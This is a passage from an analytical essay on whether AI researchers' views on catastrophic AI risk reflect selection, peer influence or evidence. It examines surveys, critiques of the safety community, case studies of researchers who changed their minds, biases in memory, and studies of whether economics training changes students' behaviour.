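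The respondents were volunteers from two forums, so the survey cannot show how common deference is among professional safety researchers. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, has a sample closer to that group. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. Seven at least partly accepted the field's best-known story, in which a misaligned AI takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer had expected less opposition to standard views.

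The interviewer deliberately looked for people with different opinions, which probably increased the disagreement. But everyone the interviewer approached accepted to some extent that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so the interviews could not reveal much disagreement about that. When asked about the field's mistakes, some of the experts named insularity and a lack of independent thought. These complaints from insiders are at least some evidence of peer influence, although people who value independent thought may notice even small lapses.

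### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Outsiders have made a stronger version of the same criticism. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They examine four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

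Ahmed and her co-authors mainly claim that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read a forecaster's prediction on a forum that dangerous AI will arrive within 20 years. A career adviser directs her towards safety research, and she enters a competition to solve a problem that the community considers urgent. Her paper then joins the literature that influences the next student. Ahmed has since gone further. The description of a podcast interview with her, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, presents the community as propped up by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency".

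If this is right, selection and socialization strengthen each other. Worried people join, their presence makes worry seem normal, and they produce material that attracts more worried people. The courses, fellowships and grants described above make this loop plausible.

But medicine has a similar loop of schools, journals and prizes, and its students still learn a great deal that is true. The important question is whether contrary evidence can interrupt the loop. We would learn more from seeing whether the judges of an AI safety competition reward a strong argument that a danger is small as readily as an equally strong argument that it is large. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, including researchers who focus on AI's present harms. Their study can therefore identify ways safety researchers might influence each other, but cannot show that this influence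 is stronger than in other fields.

The paper does not seem to have prompted much debate on LessWrong. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and could not identify the main point, but did not address the argument itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises part of the same concern. It suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths. For example, they could be missing criticism from reviewers who do not already share their assumptions.

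### Selection among arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that selection also acts on arguments, because people put more effort into producing and spreading arguments for high risk than into arguments against it. This would affect even a reader who ignored other people's opinions and considered only their reasons.

Suppose there are 100 equally good arguments about AI risk, 50 on each side. Researchers looking for dangers have found 40 of the first 50, while the few people looking for reassurance have found only 10 of the others. A reader starts with an extinction-risk estimate of 5% and studies all 50 published arguments. Each one changes the odds by a factor of 1.1, upwards or downwards. The 10 reassuring arguments cancel out 10 of the alarming ones, which leaves 30:

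new odds = (5/95) × 1.1³⁰ ≈ 0.92

This is a probability of 48%. If the reader had seen all 100 arguments, she would have stayed at 5%. She has learned by weighing reasons, but her new estimate depends mainly on which arguments people looked for. A reader who knew that four times as much effort had gone into finding alarming arguments could correct for this, because she would expect to see about four times as many of them even if the two sides were equally strong.

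Real arguments differ in quality, and many rest on the same assumptions, so one good objection may defeat 20 of them at once. Counting them is therefore a poor guide to what is true. Unequal effort may also be justified, since people tend to work on ideas that seem promising. If the alarming arguments had all turned out to be weak, fewer researchers might have wanted to add to them.

Sempere's point is still a problem for experiments that teach people the case for AI risk. If such a course makes researchers more worried, its arguments are persuasive, but an equally well-taught course on the objections might have made them less worried. Comparing the two courses would help show how much the effect depends on the choice of material.

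### AI companies and mainstream machine learning

Outside the safety community, people often face the opposite pressures. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company would lose money if she persuaded everyone that its products were too dangerous to build, and she might disappoint colleagues she likes and admires. A safety researcher's job, grants and reputation may depend on the danger being large, so it would be awkward for her to conclude that it is small. Both have a reason to examine unwelcome arguments more critically than welcome ones, though the engineer may have more money at stake.

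The pressures may also affect what researchers say in public. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing the study by Ahmed and colleagues. They think "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, a student who learned about AI only from those publications might underestimate how worried their writers were. Surveys are less prone to this problem, and the AI Impacts results show that mainstream researchers are far from unanimous that AI is safe.

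The evidence is mixed on whether industry researchers give lower estimates than academics, as we might expect if working at a company made people less worried. In the 2022 AI Impacts data, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* finds that academics were significantly more concerned about existential risk in general. But industry researchers were significantly more concerned about humans being unable to control AI, which is one of the main ways such a catastrophe could happen. In 2023 the two groups gave the same median estimate. "Industry" also includes many firms that don't build the most advanced systems.

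Even a clear gap would have several possible explanations. Worried engineers may turn down jobs at the leading companies, or accept them and later resign. Those who stay may see safeguards that outsiders don't know about, and may also come to share their managers' confidence. Employees also see unpublished failures, and some companies attract people who join because they are worried, which could partly offset these effects. Surveying the same people before and after they join would at least separate differences in who joins from later changes in their views.

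Researchers can also be worried about AI and keep working at these companies. The journalist Jasmine Sun has attended Silicon Valley parties and conferences and interviewed AI researchers off the record. Introducing an interview with her, Zershaaneh Qureshi writes that many of these researchers expect AI to displace huge numbers of workers and some think it might kill everyone, but "they're building it anyway." Off-the-record conversations may reveal opinions that people would hide from their employers, but they don't show how common those opinions are. If people can accept the danger without resigning, a company can keep an employee without changing her beliefs. It may be enough that she thinks somebody less careful would replace her.

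Companies and the safety community also overlap more than the comparison suggests. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its mentors' employers, so company staff help to choose and train new safety researchers. A safety researcher at one of these companies faces both sets of incentives, because her salary depends on the company's success and her role depends on the belief that its products could be dangerous.

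For this reason, a high estimate from somebody at an AI company does not always go against that person's interests. The high estimate from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, may embarrass his employer, but it also supports the case for his own work. Incentives would less easily explain the same estimate from an engineer whose only job was to make models more powerful, or a very low estimate from a safety researcher whose funders expected a high one.

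## Accounts by researchers who changed their minds

Jacob Coxon spent three years making AI models more powerful, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their stock, so he had no Anthropic shares to protect.

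Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* traces his worry about AI back to school, where he read *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. His resignation may therefore not mark a conversion to serious concern about catastrophic risk from AI, though it looks like one. At OpenAI he still worried about superintelligent machines, but he assumed that governments would slow development if necessary. When a friend urged him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous, he stayed.

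By 2026 he had probably changed his mind about how much time was left and whether anyone would intervene. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he gave rapidly accelerating capabilities as his main reason and also cited the lack of any known way to control the systems. The clearest change, though, was in what he was prepared to do. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, so people with much the same belief can make opposite decisions.

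Coxon's concern may also have influenced his choice of colleagues. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 hoping to find more emphasis on safety, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*.

Coxon had almost no public presence online before he resigned, so his earlier views are known mostly from what he and his acquaintances recalled afterwards. A case should count as a conversion, or as a deconversion (a change away from serious concern), only if both the earlier and the later view are on public record, preferably in the person's own words at the time. By this rule, Coxon's resignation does not count as a conversion.

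### New capabilities

The earlier views of Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, are easier to establish because a journalist recorded them eight years before he became famous for his warnings. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 article in The New Yorker, describes a meeting in London where Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

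In May 2023, Fortune quoted Hinton as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he had once thought this would take up to 50 years and now tentatively expected it in 5 to 20.

Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had long assumed computer models were less powerful than the brain. Then he saw models such as GPT-4 begin to do commonsense reasoning. They had far fewer connections than a brain, yet by his estimate they held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. He also considered that when one copy of a model learns something, every other copy can have it at once, whereas a physicist needs years to teach a student quantum mechanics. He concluded that digital intelligence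 might be better than biological intelligence.

Judging by what he said in 2015, Hinton changed his mind about less than the headlines suggested. He moved his estimated date for AI from 2070 or later to between 2028 and 2043, at least 27 years earlier. But in 2015 he already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine, telling The New Yorker that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. In a survey that year, his answers would have resembled a safety researcher's on whether humans could control superintelligent AI, but probably everyone else's on extinction within 50 years.

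Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind before he left Google, so new colleagues cannot have persuaded him, although his existing ones might have. He told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving, as Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports, and announced it in May. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason for leaving, so speaking out risked less of his career than it would have for a younger engineer.

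Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, changed his mind in the same months. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes the process in unusual detail. For most of a research career that began in 1986, he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In about 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of advanced AI. He understood the argument but still thought AI research was, on balance, going well.

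When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. Its developers had probably done little more than add computing power and training, and scale had brought machines much further than he expected. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that he thought might supply some of the missing reasoning. For both reasons, he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

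Bengio read more about AI safety after his concern had begun to grow, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. This order matters when interpreting the correlation Field found between knowing safety concepts and taking the risks seriously. A survey in late 2023 would have found Bengio both worried and familiar with the literature, but he had done much of the reading after he became worried.

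Even so, Russell's book may have contributed to the change four years later. The probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI by a certain date is the probability that such AI arrives by then, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI arrives) × P(catastrophe | AI arrives)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher initially sees a 10% chance that advanced AI will arrive and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it does. An impressive new model can raise the first estimate, and an argument about control can raise the second.

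| Invented example | Arrival | Catastrophe if it arrives | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| After the argument alone | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| After the new model alone | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| After both | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The book or the new model alone adds less than two percentage points, but together they add almost 18. A researcher would remember whichever came second as the cause, because most of the rise followed it. If the book came first, an experimenter who measured beliefs right after the reading would record a tiny effect and might wrongly conclude that the book's argument was unimportant.

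Bengio's case is weaker than Hinton's in one respect, because his essay describes his earlier view from memory, after he had abandoned it. A remark he made in April 2023, while his views were still changing, supports the essay. Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quotes him as saying that a year earlier he probably would not have signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Bengio did not change employers before he changed his mind, but by the time he wrote the essay he had discussed it with people who worked on AI safety, such as David Krueger, whom he thanks at the end. He also credits Hinton with explaining why machines that reached human-level intelligence would soon surpass it.

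Bengio presents his change of mind as partly moral. To take the risk seriously, he had to ask whether the work he had built his identity on might be harmful, and he thought about his 20-month-old grandchild. He suspects that many researchers find comfort in reassuring arguments because the alternative is painful. This may explain why some people resist the conclusion that the risk is serious, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is correct. He acknowledges that biases probably affect his own thinking too.

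Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, seems at first to have changed his mind even more sharply. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he used absurd questions to show how little the language model GPT-3 understood. Matuschak quotes him saying of AI in a 2023 interview, "I think it's terrifying. I hate it." By then, systems had improved much faster than he had expected. He remained a university professor throughout.

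But Hofstadter was already afraid of AI in 2014. His former student Melanie Mitchell opens her 2019 book on AI with a meeting that year at Google, where he told the company's engineers that he was terrified. He feared that a machine might make human creativity seem shallow by imitating it with a few simple tricks. The record therefore shows a clear change in what he thought language models could do, but a less clear change in how much he feared AI.

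### Arguments and the silence of experts

Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind long before any AI system could hold a conversation. In a 1996 essay, written as a teenager, he urged people to create superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to help build it. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right on its own. Over the next few years he decided he was wrong, because a machine could be extremely good at achieving goals that are terrible for people. By the mid-2000s he was publishing what The New Yorker calls "a stream of literature on the dangers of A.I."

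In autobiographical essays from 2008, Yudkowsky attributes the change to reasoning about goals. He was running his own organisation, so no new employer could have pushed him towards the view. Members of the online groups where he spent much of his time discussing the future of technology may have influenced him, but most of them were more enthusiastic than afraid.

The best-documented conversion is Holden Karnofsky's, though he did not build AI himself but co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In about 2007, people who worried about AI began asking him to take the Singularity Institute seriously. A transcript from GiveWell (2011) records him raising doubts with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) called the institute's case "both wrong and poorly argued".

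Karnofsky's main technical objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it displays the best route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. An advanced AI could likewise calculate which action would best serve some purpose and report the answer, whereas an agent would carry out the action itself. Karnofsky thought that tools were safer and that almost all software already worked like them. If someone switched on a superintelligent agent that its designers believed to be safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%.

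Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016) lists his view of the risk as one of the three. The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains how that view changed. In 2012 he believed that any important subject had qualified experts. Since hardly any computer scientists endorsed the institute's arguments, he assumed that they had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish.

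He then looked for objections. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning, and they told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 with much the same message as the institute's. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule the book, but Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms convincing. Nobody seemed to be using his own distinction between tools and agents. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 settled the matter for him.

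Some simple arithmetic shows why silence could persuade him, and when it should not. Suppose he was 80% confident in 2012 that experts had a strong objection. If they had one, there might be only a 10% chance that nobody would produce it in reply to a widely discussed book. If they had none, there might be a 90% chance that he would hear nothing convincing. After hearing nothing convincing, his confidence should fall to:

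(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

But if experts with good objections stay silent half the time, the 0.1 becomes 0.5 and his confidence falls only to 69%. The result therefore depends heavily on why the experts were quiet. Bostrom told The New Yorker that academics avoided the subject for fear of being mistaken for cranks. That fear would discourage supporters more than critics, since a professor risks little by explaining why an idea is silly. Critics may also have stayed quiet because they saw no reason to spend time refuting an idea they found silly.

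Karnofsky also had technical reasons for changing his mind. As he learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. He also learned that people can rarely see how a deep neural network reaches its answers, which weakened his hope that an advanced system would display its reasoning. By early 2015 he considered the danger real, and in 2016 he argued that reducing it was an outstanding opportunity for donors.

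He moved to a new city and made new friends before he changed his mind, so peer influence is harder to rule out for him than for Hinton. He reports that as he came to think more highly of effective altruists, he became more inclined to trust arguments associated with them. This deference was perhaps sensible, if he had good reason to respect their judgement. But the people he had recently met in machine learning were not especially worried, and he drew his conclusion partly from their indifference.

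### People who became less worried

In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their move doesn't show that they stopped fearing AI, though some people who fear it saw the move as a defection, because people can study AI trends without fearing AI. Leaving Anthropic is equally poor evidence that someone has come to fear AI, since many people who already do work at companies that build it. To conclude that any of the three changed his mind, we would need a dated statement that he considered catastrophe a serious danger and a later one that he did not.

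Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2023 essay is a clear example of the second kind of statement. They argued that AI is easy to control, and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. They knew the safety literature well enough to criticise it in detail, but this does not show that they once accepted its arguments for the danger. Without an equally clear earlier statement that they were worried, they count as informed sceptics.

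The best-measured shift away from concern is small. In Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration, some of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of extinction risk, but the group as a whole remained very worried. The project recorded both their earlier and later estimates, so the comparison does not rely on memory.

It may be harder to document researchers who stop worrying about AI risk than those who start, even if both changes are equally common. A newly worried researcher has an urgent reason to tell people, and her warning is more persuasive if she says she used to be unworried. An engineer who gradually stops worrying has less reason to write about it, and may just leave a reading group and return to his ordinary work. However, his earlier worry is more likely to be on record than her earlier lack of worry, because people who think AI could kill everyone tend to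 tell others.

### Causes and order of events

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Cause named | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 1996: hasten superintelligence | Early 2000s: it could have disastrous goals | An argument | Stayed at the institute he had founded |
| Karnofsky | 2012: the case for the institute's work is wrong | 2015–16: the risk is real and a priority for donors | Lack of good objections; advances in machine learning | Changed after moving to San Francisco |
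| Hinton | 2015: AI no sooner than 2070, and hard to control | 2023: 5 to 20 years away | New capabilities; how models share knowledge | Changed before leaving Google |
| Bengio | Decades to centuries away (recalled in 2023) | 2023: 5 to 20 years away, and nobody can yet control it | New capabilities, then arguments; moral reflection | Changed without moving employer |
| Hofstadter | 2022: language models understand little | 2023: AI is terrifying | New capabilities | Changed without moving employer |
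| Coxon (not counted) | Worried since school (recalled in 2026) | 2026: the companies are gambling with lives | Faster progress | Resigned after years of worry |

The three who changed their minds in 2023 did so because of new AI capabilities, whereas Yudkowsky and Karnofsky relied more on arguments and on how other people responded to them. The difference may be due to when they changed their minds rather than to their personalities, since GPT-4 did not exist in 2002.

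None of the five says he adopted his new view to please his colleagues, but this is weak evidence against socialization, because few people would notice such a motive in themselves and even fewer would publish it. The timing of Hinton's and Bengio's changes is somewhat stronger evidence. Both became alarmed while most of the people they worked with were not, so local pressure to conform is an unlikely explanation.

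### Belief change after decades in the field

Bengio had worked on AI for about 37 years when he changed his mind, and Hinton had worked on it even longer. Both had considered the subject before and had long been established enough to say what they liked. Their reasons for entering the field cannot by themselves explain why they shortened their timelines in 2023, so selection on entry does not fully explain what AI researchers believe.

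Selection could still affect who changes their mind. LeCun had a similar career to Hinton and Bengio, won the same prize for related work and could see the same new systems, yet he still regards the probability of extinction as effectively zero. Perhaps Hinton and Bengio had always been more willing to follow an argument to an alarming conclusion, and would have been in any other profession. If so, they would still have needed something like ChatGPT to prompt the change.

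Researchers who change their minds late in their careers can still count towards selection on entry, as can students who become worried before they apply for a safety fellowship. If GPT-4 alarms a machine-learning professor and he starts a safety laboratory a year later, a survey of new safety researchers will record his high estimate of AI risk as one he held before entering the field.

Five famous cases can show that large changes happen, but they cannot account for much of the difference between groups. If five researchers out of 1,000 raised their estimates from 1% to 50%, the group's average would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A gap as large as the one between safety researchers and their colleagues would require far more conversions, or some other cause.

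### Which changes become public

Coxon's posts about his resignation drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at non-profits that had long warned of catastrophe quickly amplified them. Opponents of AI regulation would presumably have promoted a famous safety researcher who said the danger was imaginary just as eagerly. But news organisations prefer to cover scientists who fear what they have invented over those who have become slightly less worried about it.

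The resulting distortion can be large. Suppose that in one year 30 of 1,000 researchers become much more worried and another 30 become much less worried. If newspapers and online forums report ten of the first group and one of the second, readers will hear about 11 changes of mind. Ten of those (91%) will be towards worry, even though equal numbers of researchers moved in each direction.

Prominent researchers' changes of mind can be a misleading guide to opinion in the field. Hinton and Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, issued their warnings in the spring of 2023, but far fewer than two thirds of AI researchers became publicly alarmed. Researchers' average estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, though a change in the venues surveyed may be part of the reason.

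Little-known researchers who change their minds, in either direction, are missing from the public record. A doctoral student who becomes frightened and switches to safety research may never write about it. The same goes for a safety researcher whose experiments keep failing to produce the dangerous behaviour she expected. Together, these researchers affect the average opinion more than Hinton does because there are more of them.

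### How memory changes the story

People often misremember their former opinions. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment in which American high school students gave their opinions on busing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. Days later, the students discussed the subject in groups that included a persuasive student secretly working for the experimenters, and many of them changed sides. When the experimenters asked what they had originally answered, the students remembered opinions much closer to their new ones than their original answers had been.

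If AI researchers remember the same way, many real changes will go unnoticed. A professor who slowly became concerned between 2015 and 2025 might sincerely say that he had always thought AI was dangerous. In a survey that asked about past opinions, he would look like a case of selection on entry.

People who expect to have changed can also remember a bigger change than actually occurred. In a 1984 study, Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned university students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not raise grades, but students who took it later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course seem to have worked. Those on the waiting list showed no such bias. Similarly, a researcher who believes his views changed sharply in 2023 may remember having been more complacent than he was.

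Journalists can simplify the story further. TIME reports that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction when he encountered ChatGPT, but in his own essay he says he first looked for its mistakes and became impressed over the next month or two. Accounts of Hinton's earlier timeline also differ. In 2015 he said that AI would take at least 55 years, but Smithsonian Magazine gives his old estimate as up to 50. The magazine may have rounded his figure, or he may have shortened it gradually before 2023, which would make his change of mind less sudden than he remembered.

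Remembering a past opinion accurately is also easier than identifying what changed it. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. A researcher who says that GPT-4 changed her mind may similarly leave out that three people she admired had signed an open letter.

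Karnofsky's account is the easiest to check, because he links to what he wrote at the time. He remembers thinking, even when he was sceptical of the institute, that the subject deserved more serious attention. An early GiveWell blog post supports this. It says that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. The old posts are less useful for checking his motives. Karnofsky admitted in 2016 that he was "not entirely sure" why he had started to think harder about the institute five years earlier.

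## What better-studied professions show

Researchers have used donation records and court decisions, which do not depend on anyone's memory, to study whether a profession attracts people with certain attitudes or changes people after they join. The longest-running dispute is about economics students, and the conclusion changed when researchers began to follow the same students over time.

### Economics students in the laboratory

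Many economic models assume that people act out of self-interest, so critics have long suspected that studying economics makes students selfish. But selfish students may simply be more likely to choose economics.

*Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reports eleven experiments on contributions to a shared fund. Each player divided some money between a private account, which paid back exactly what the player put in, and a public account, which the experimenters multiplied and split equally among the group. The group earned most if everyone put all their money into the public account, but each player earned most by contributing nothing to it. Economics graduate students contributed 20% of their money on average, compared with 49% for everyone else.

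The other players were school pupils and undergraduates, about half of them female, whereas most economics graduate students were men. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) later pointed out in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* that men tend to cooperate less in such games. Even a perfect comparison group could not have shown what the economists were like before their training.

John Carter and Michael Irons (1991) addressed that problem by including students who had just started economics. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. In both roles, economics students acted more like the self-interest model predicts than other students did. Because the beginners already differed from other students, Carter and Irons concluded that "economists are born, not made". But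 they had given the role of proposer to whoever scored higher in a word game, and economics students may have been more inclined to think that a higher score entitled them to more money.

Frank and colleagues found some evidence for the opposite conclusion. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players privately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $3 and the other player gets nothing, so defecting always pays better, whatever the other player does. In 267 games, economics majors defected 60% of the time and other students 39%. Adjusting for sex, year of study and the rules of the game reduced the gap to 17 percentage points. The gap almost disappeared (29% against 26%) when players could promise each other to cooperate, even though the promises were unenforceable.

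To test for an effect of training, Frank and colleagues compared younger and older students in the games without promises.

| Share of choices to defect | First two years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |
| Gap in points | 20.0 | 29.8 |

About two thirds of the final gap already existed in the first two years. The remaining 10 points appeared because students of other subjects were more cooperative towards the end of their degrees than earlier on, while economics majors hardly differed. Training could explain this, but the older and younger students were different people. If a few uncooperative students had switched into economics in their second year, the gap would have widened without anyone's behaviour changing.

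Frank and colleagues also questioned the same students in the first and last weeks of a term. They asked, for example, whether a stranger would return a lost envelope containing $100, and whether the students themselves would. Answers became more cynical in an economics class whose lecturer emphasised the prisoner's dilemma than in one whose lecturer did not, and least cynical in an astronomy class. Because the same students answered both times, this is better evidence that training has an effect.

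The effect may have been partly learning, though. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen argue in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996) that students who come to expect less honesty from strangers may have become more accurate, because an initial belief that, say, 80% of people would return the money may be too high. This objection does not apply to the questions about what the students would do themselves, but those answers were only statements of intent. Yezer and colleagues tested behaviour with a "lost letter" experiment and found economics students more cooperative than others.

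### Following the same students

The University of Zurich asks its students every semester whether they want to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. *Political Economists Are Neither Selfish nor Indoctrinated* (Frey and Meier, 2001) analysed 96,783 of these decisions made by 28,586 students between 1998 and 2001. Economics and business students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students.

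Economics and business students were already less likely to give than other students when they made their first decision, before attending any lectures. The gap was about 3 percentage points after adjusting for characteristics such as age and sex. At first sight, training seemed to widen it. When students moved on to advanced courses, after an exam at about two years, economics and business students became 6.7 percentage points less likely to give, relative to the change among other students.

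But many students fail the exam, so those on the advanced courses are a different group from those who started. Frey and Meier therefore compared each student's later decisions with the same student's earlier ones. This method can use only students who changed their decision at least once, which left 7,129. Among them, the apparent effect of the advanced stage disappeared. The estimate turned slightly positive, but chance could easily explain that. The 6.7 points probably came from differences in who reached the advanced courses.

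The result is weaker evidence against a gradual effect. Frey and Meier also estimated how each extra semester of economics changed the odds of giving. They write that this estimate did not have the sign that indoctrination would produce, but in their table it is small and negative. At the estimated rate, eight semesters would lower a student's chance of giving from 68% to 64%. The data are also consistent with no effect, or with a fall to 53%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

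Selection also worked within the subject. Students choose between business and economics proper only after the exam, but university records from their first two years show that 73% of the future economists had given to a fund, compared with 61% of the future business students. Frey and Meier (2005), in *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?*, conclude that business students account for almost the whole selection effect. Earlier researchers who described economists as selfish may have been observing a trait of business students.

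In *Selection or indoctrination*, Bauman and Rose (2011) did a similar study at the University of Washington, matching donations to the economics courses each student had taken. Economics majors gave less than other students, but their courses did not reduce their giving further. Students of other subjects gave less after taking economics. According to a summary by the blogger Guptara (2011), an introductory course reduced their likelihood of giving by 2%, and an intermediate course by 3.7% to 7.9%. Perhaps the majors were already so reluctant to give that a course could not change them much.

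The blog Offsetting Behaviour objects that neither Washington fund was an ordinary charity. One paid for consumer and public-interest activism, and the other lobbied for affordable tuition and student aid. A student who learns in an economics course that some consumer regulations backfire might stop donating to activists without becoming less generous. Bauman replied in the comments on The Big Questions' *Alas, Poor Yoram* (2011) that the Zurich funds helped needy and foreign students, and economists gave less there too. This supports his finding about majors but not the one about other students, because the Zurich study found no clear effect of training.

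### A lottery for university places

Even when researchers follow the same people over time, those who enter a field might have changed differently from others anyway. A lottery for entry solves this problem. If equally qualified people apply for a course and chance decides who gets in, the winners and losers should on average have been equally generous beforehand and equally likely to become more generous anyway. Any systematic difference later must come from the result of the draw.

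Swedish universities hold such lotteries when applicants tie for a programme's last places. In *The Cascade Identity*, Bengtsson and Engström (2026) studied 11,604 groups of tied applicants between 2008 and 2021, with about 150,000 observations in total. They used tax records to find out who later gave to charity. Someone has to give money to be recorded as a donor, so this measure is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer.

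Some losers get into the same field another year, and some winners never enrol. The simple difference between winners and losers therefore understates the effect of admission, and the researchers have to scale it up:

effect of admission = difference in giving / difference in admission

For example, if a good draw raised the chance of giving by 1 point and the chance of admission by 25 points, the effect of admission would be 1/0.25, or 4 points.

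| Field | Effect of admission on the chance of giving (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Business and economics | 0.4 | −2.2 to 3.0 |
| Other social science | 1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 3.5 | 0.6 to 6.5 |
| Health, except medicine | 4.5 | 0.7 to 8.3 |
| Teaching | 5.6 | 1.4 to 9.9 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 0.9 to 10.8 |

Studying business looks unlikely to have a large harmful effect on charitable giving, but Bengtsson and Engström go too far in calling the effect "precisely zero". Only about 10% of applicants gave to charity in 2021, so the confidence interval allows for anything from a fall of a fifth to a rise of nearly a third in the share who give.

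The estimates suggest that business students give less than others mainly because other fields make their students more generous. Neither side in the original dispute had paid much attention to this possibility. The evidence is only moderate, since the intervals for business and medicine overlap, and a small group of miscellaneous programmes had a negative estimate. Each estimate also compares a field with whatever its applicants would otherwise have done, which differs between fields. Many rejected teaching applicants probably did not go to university at all, whereas rejected business applicants often studied something else.

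The lottery does not measure selection, because everyone in it had applied to the field. It also does not show why admission changed people. Medical students may give more because of what they learn about illness, because their classmates give, or because they later earn more.

### Judges on an economics course

Federal judges in the United States are useful for studying the effects of training because they serve for life, so few leave, and they were not appointed for their interest in economics. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute invited them to a two-week economics course, with lecturers including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studied the decisions judges made after attending.

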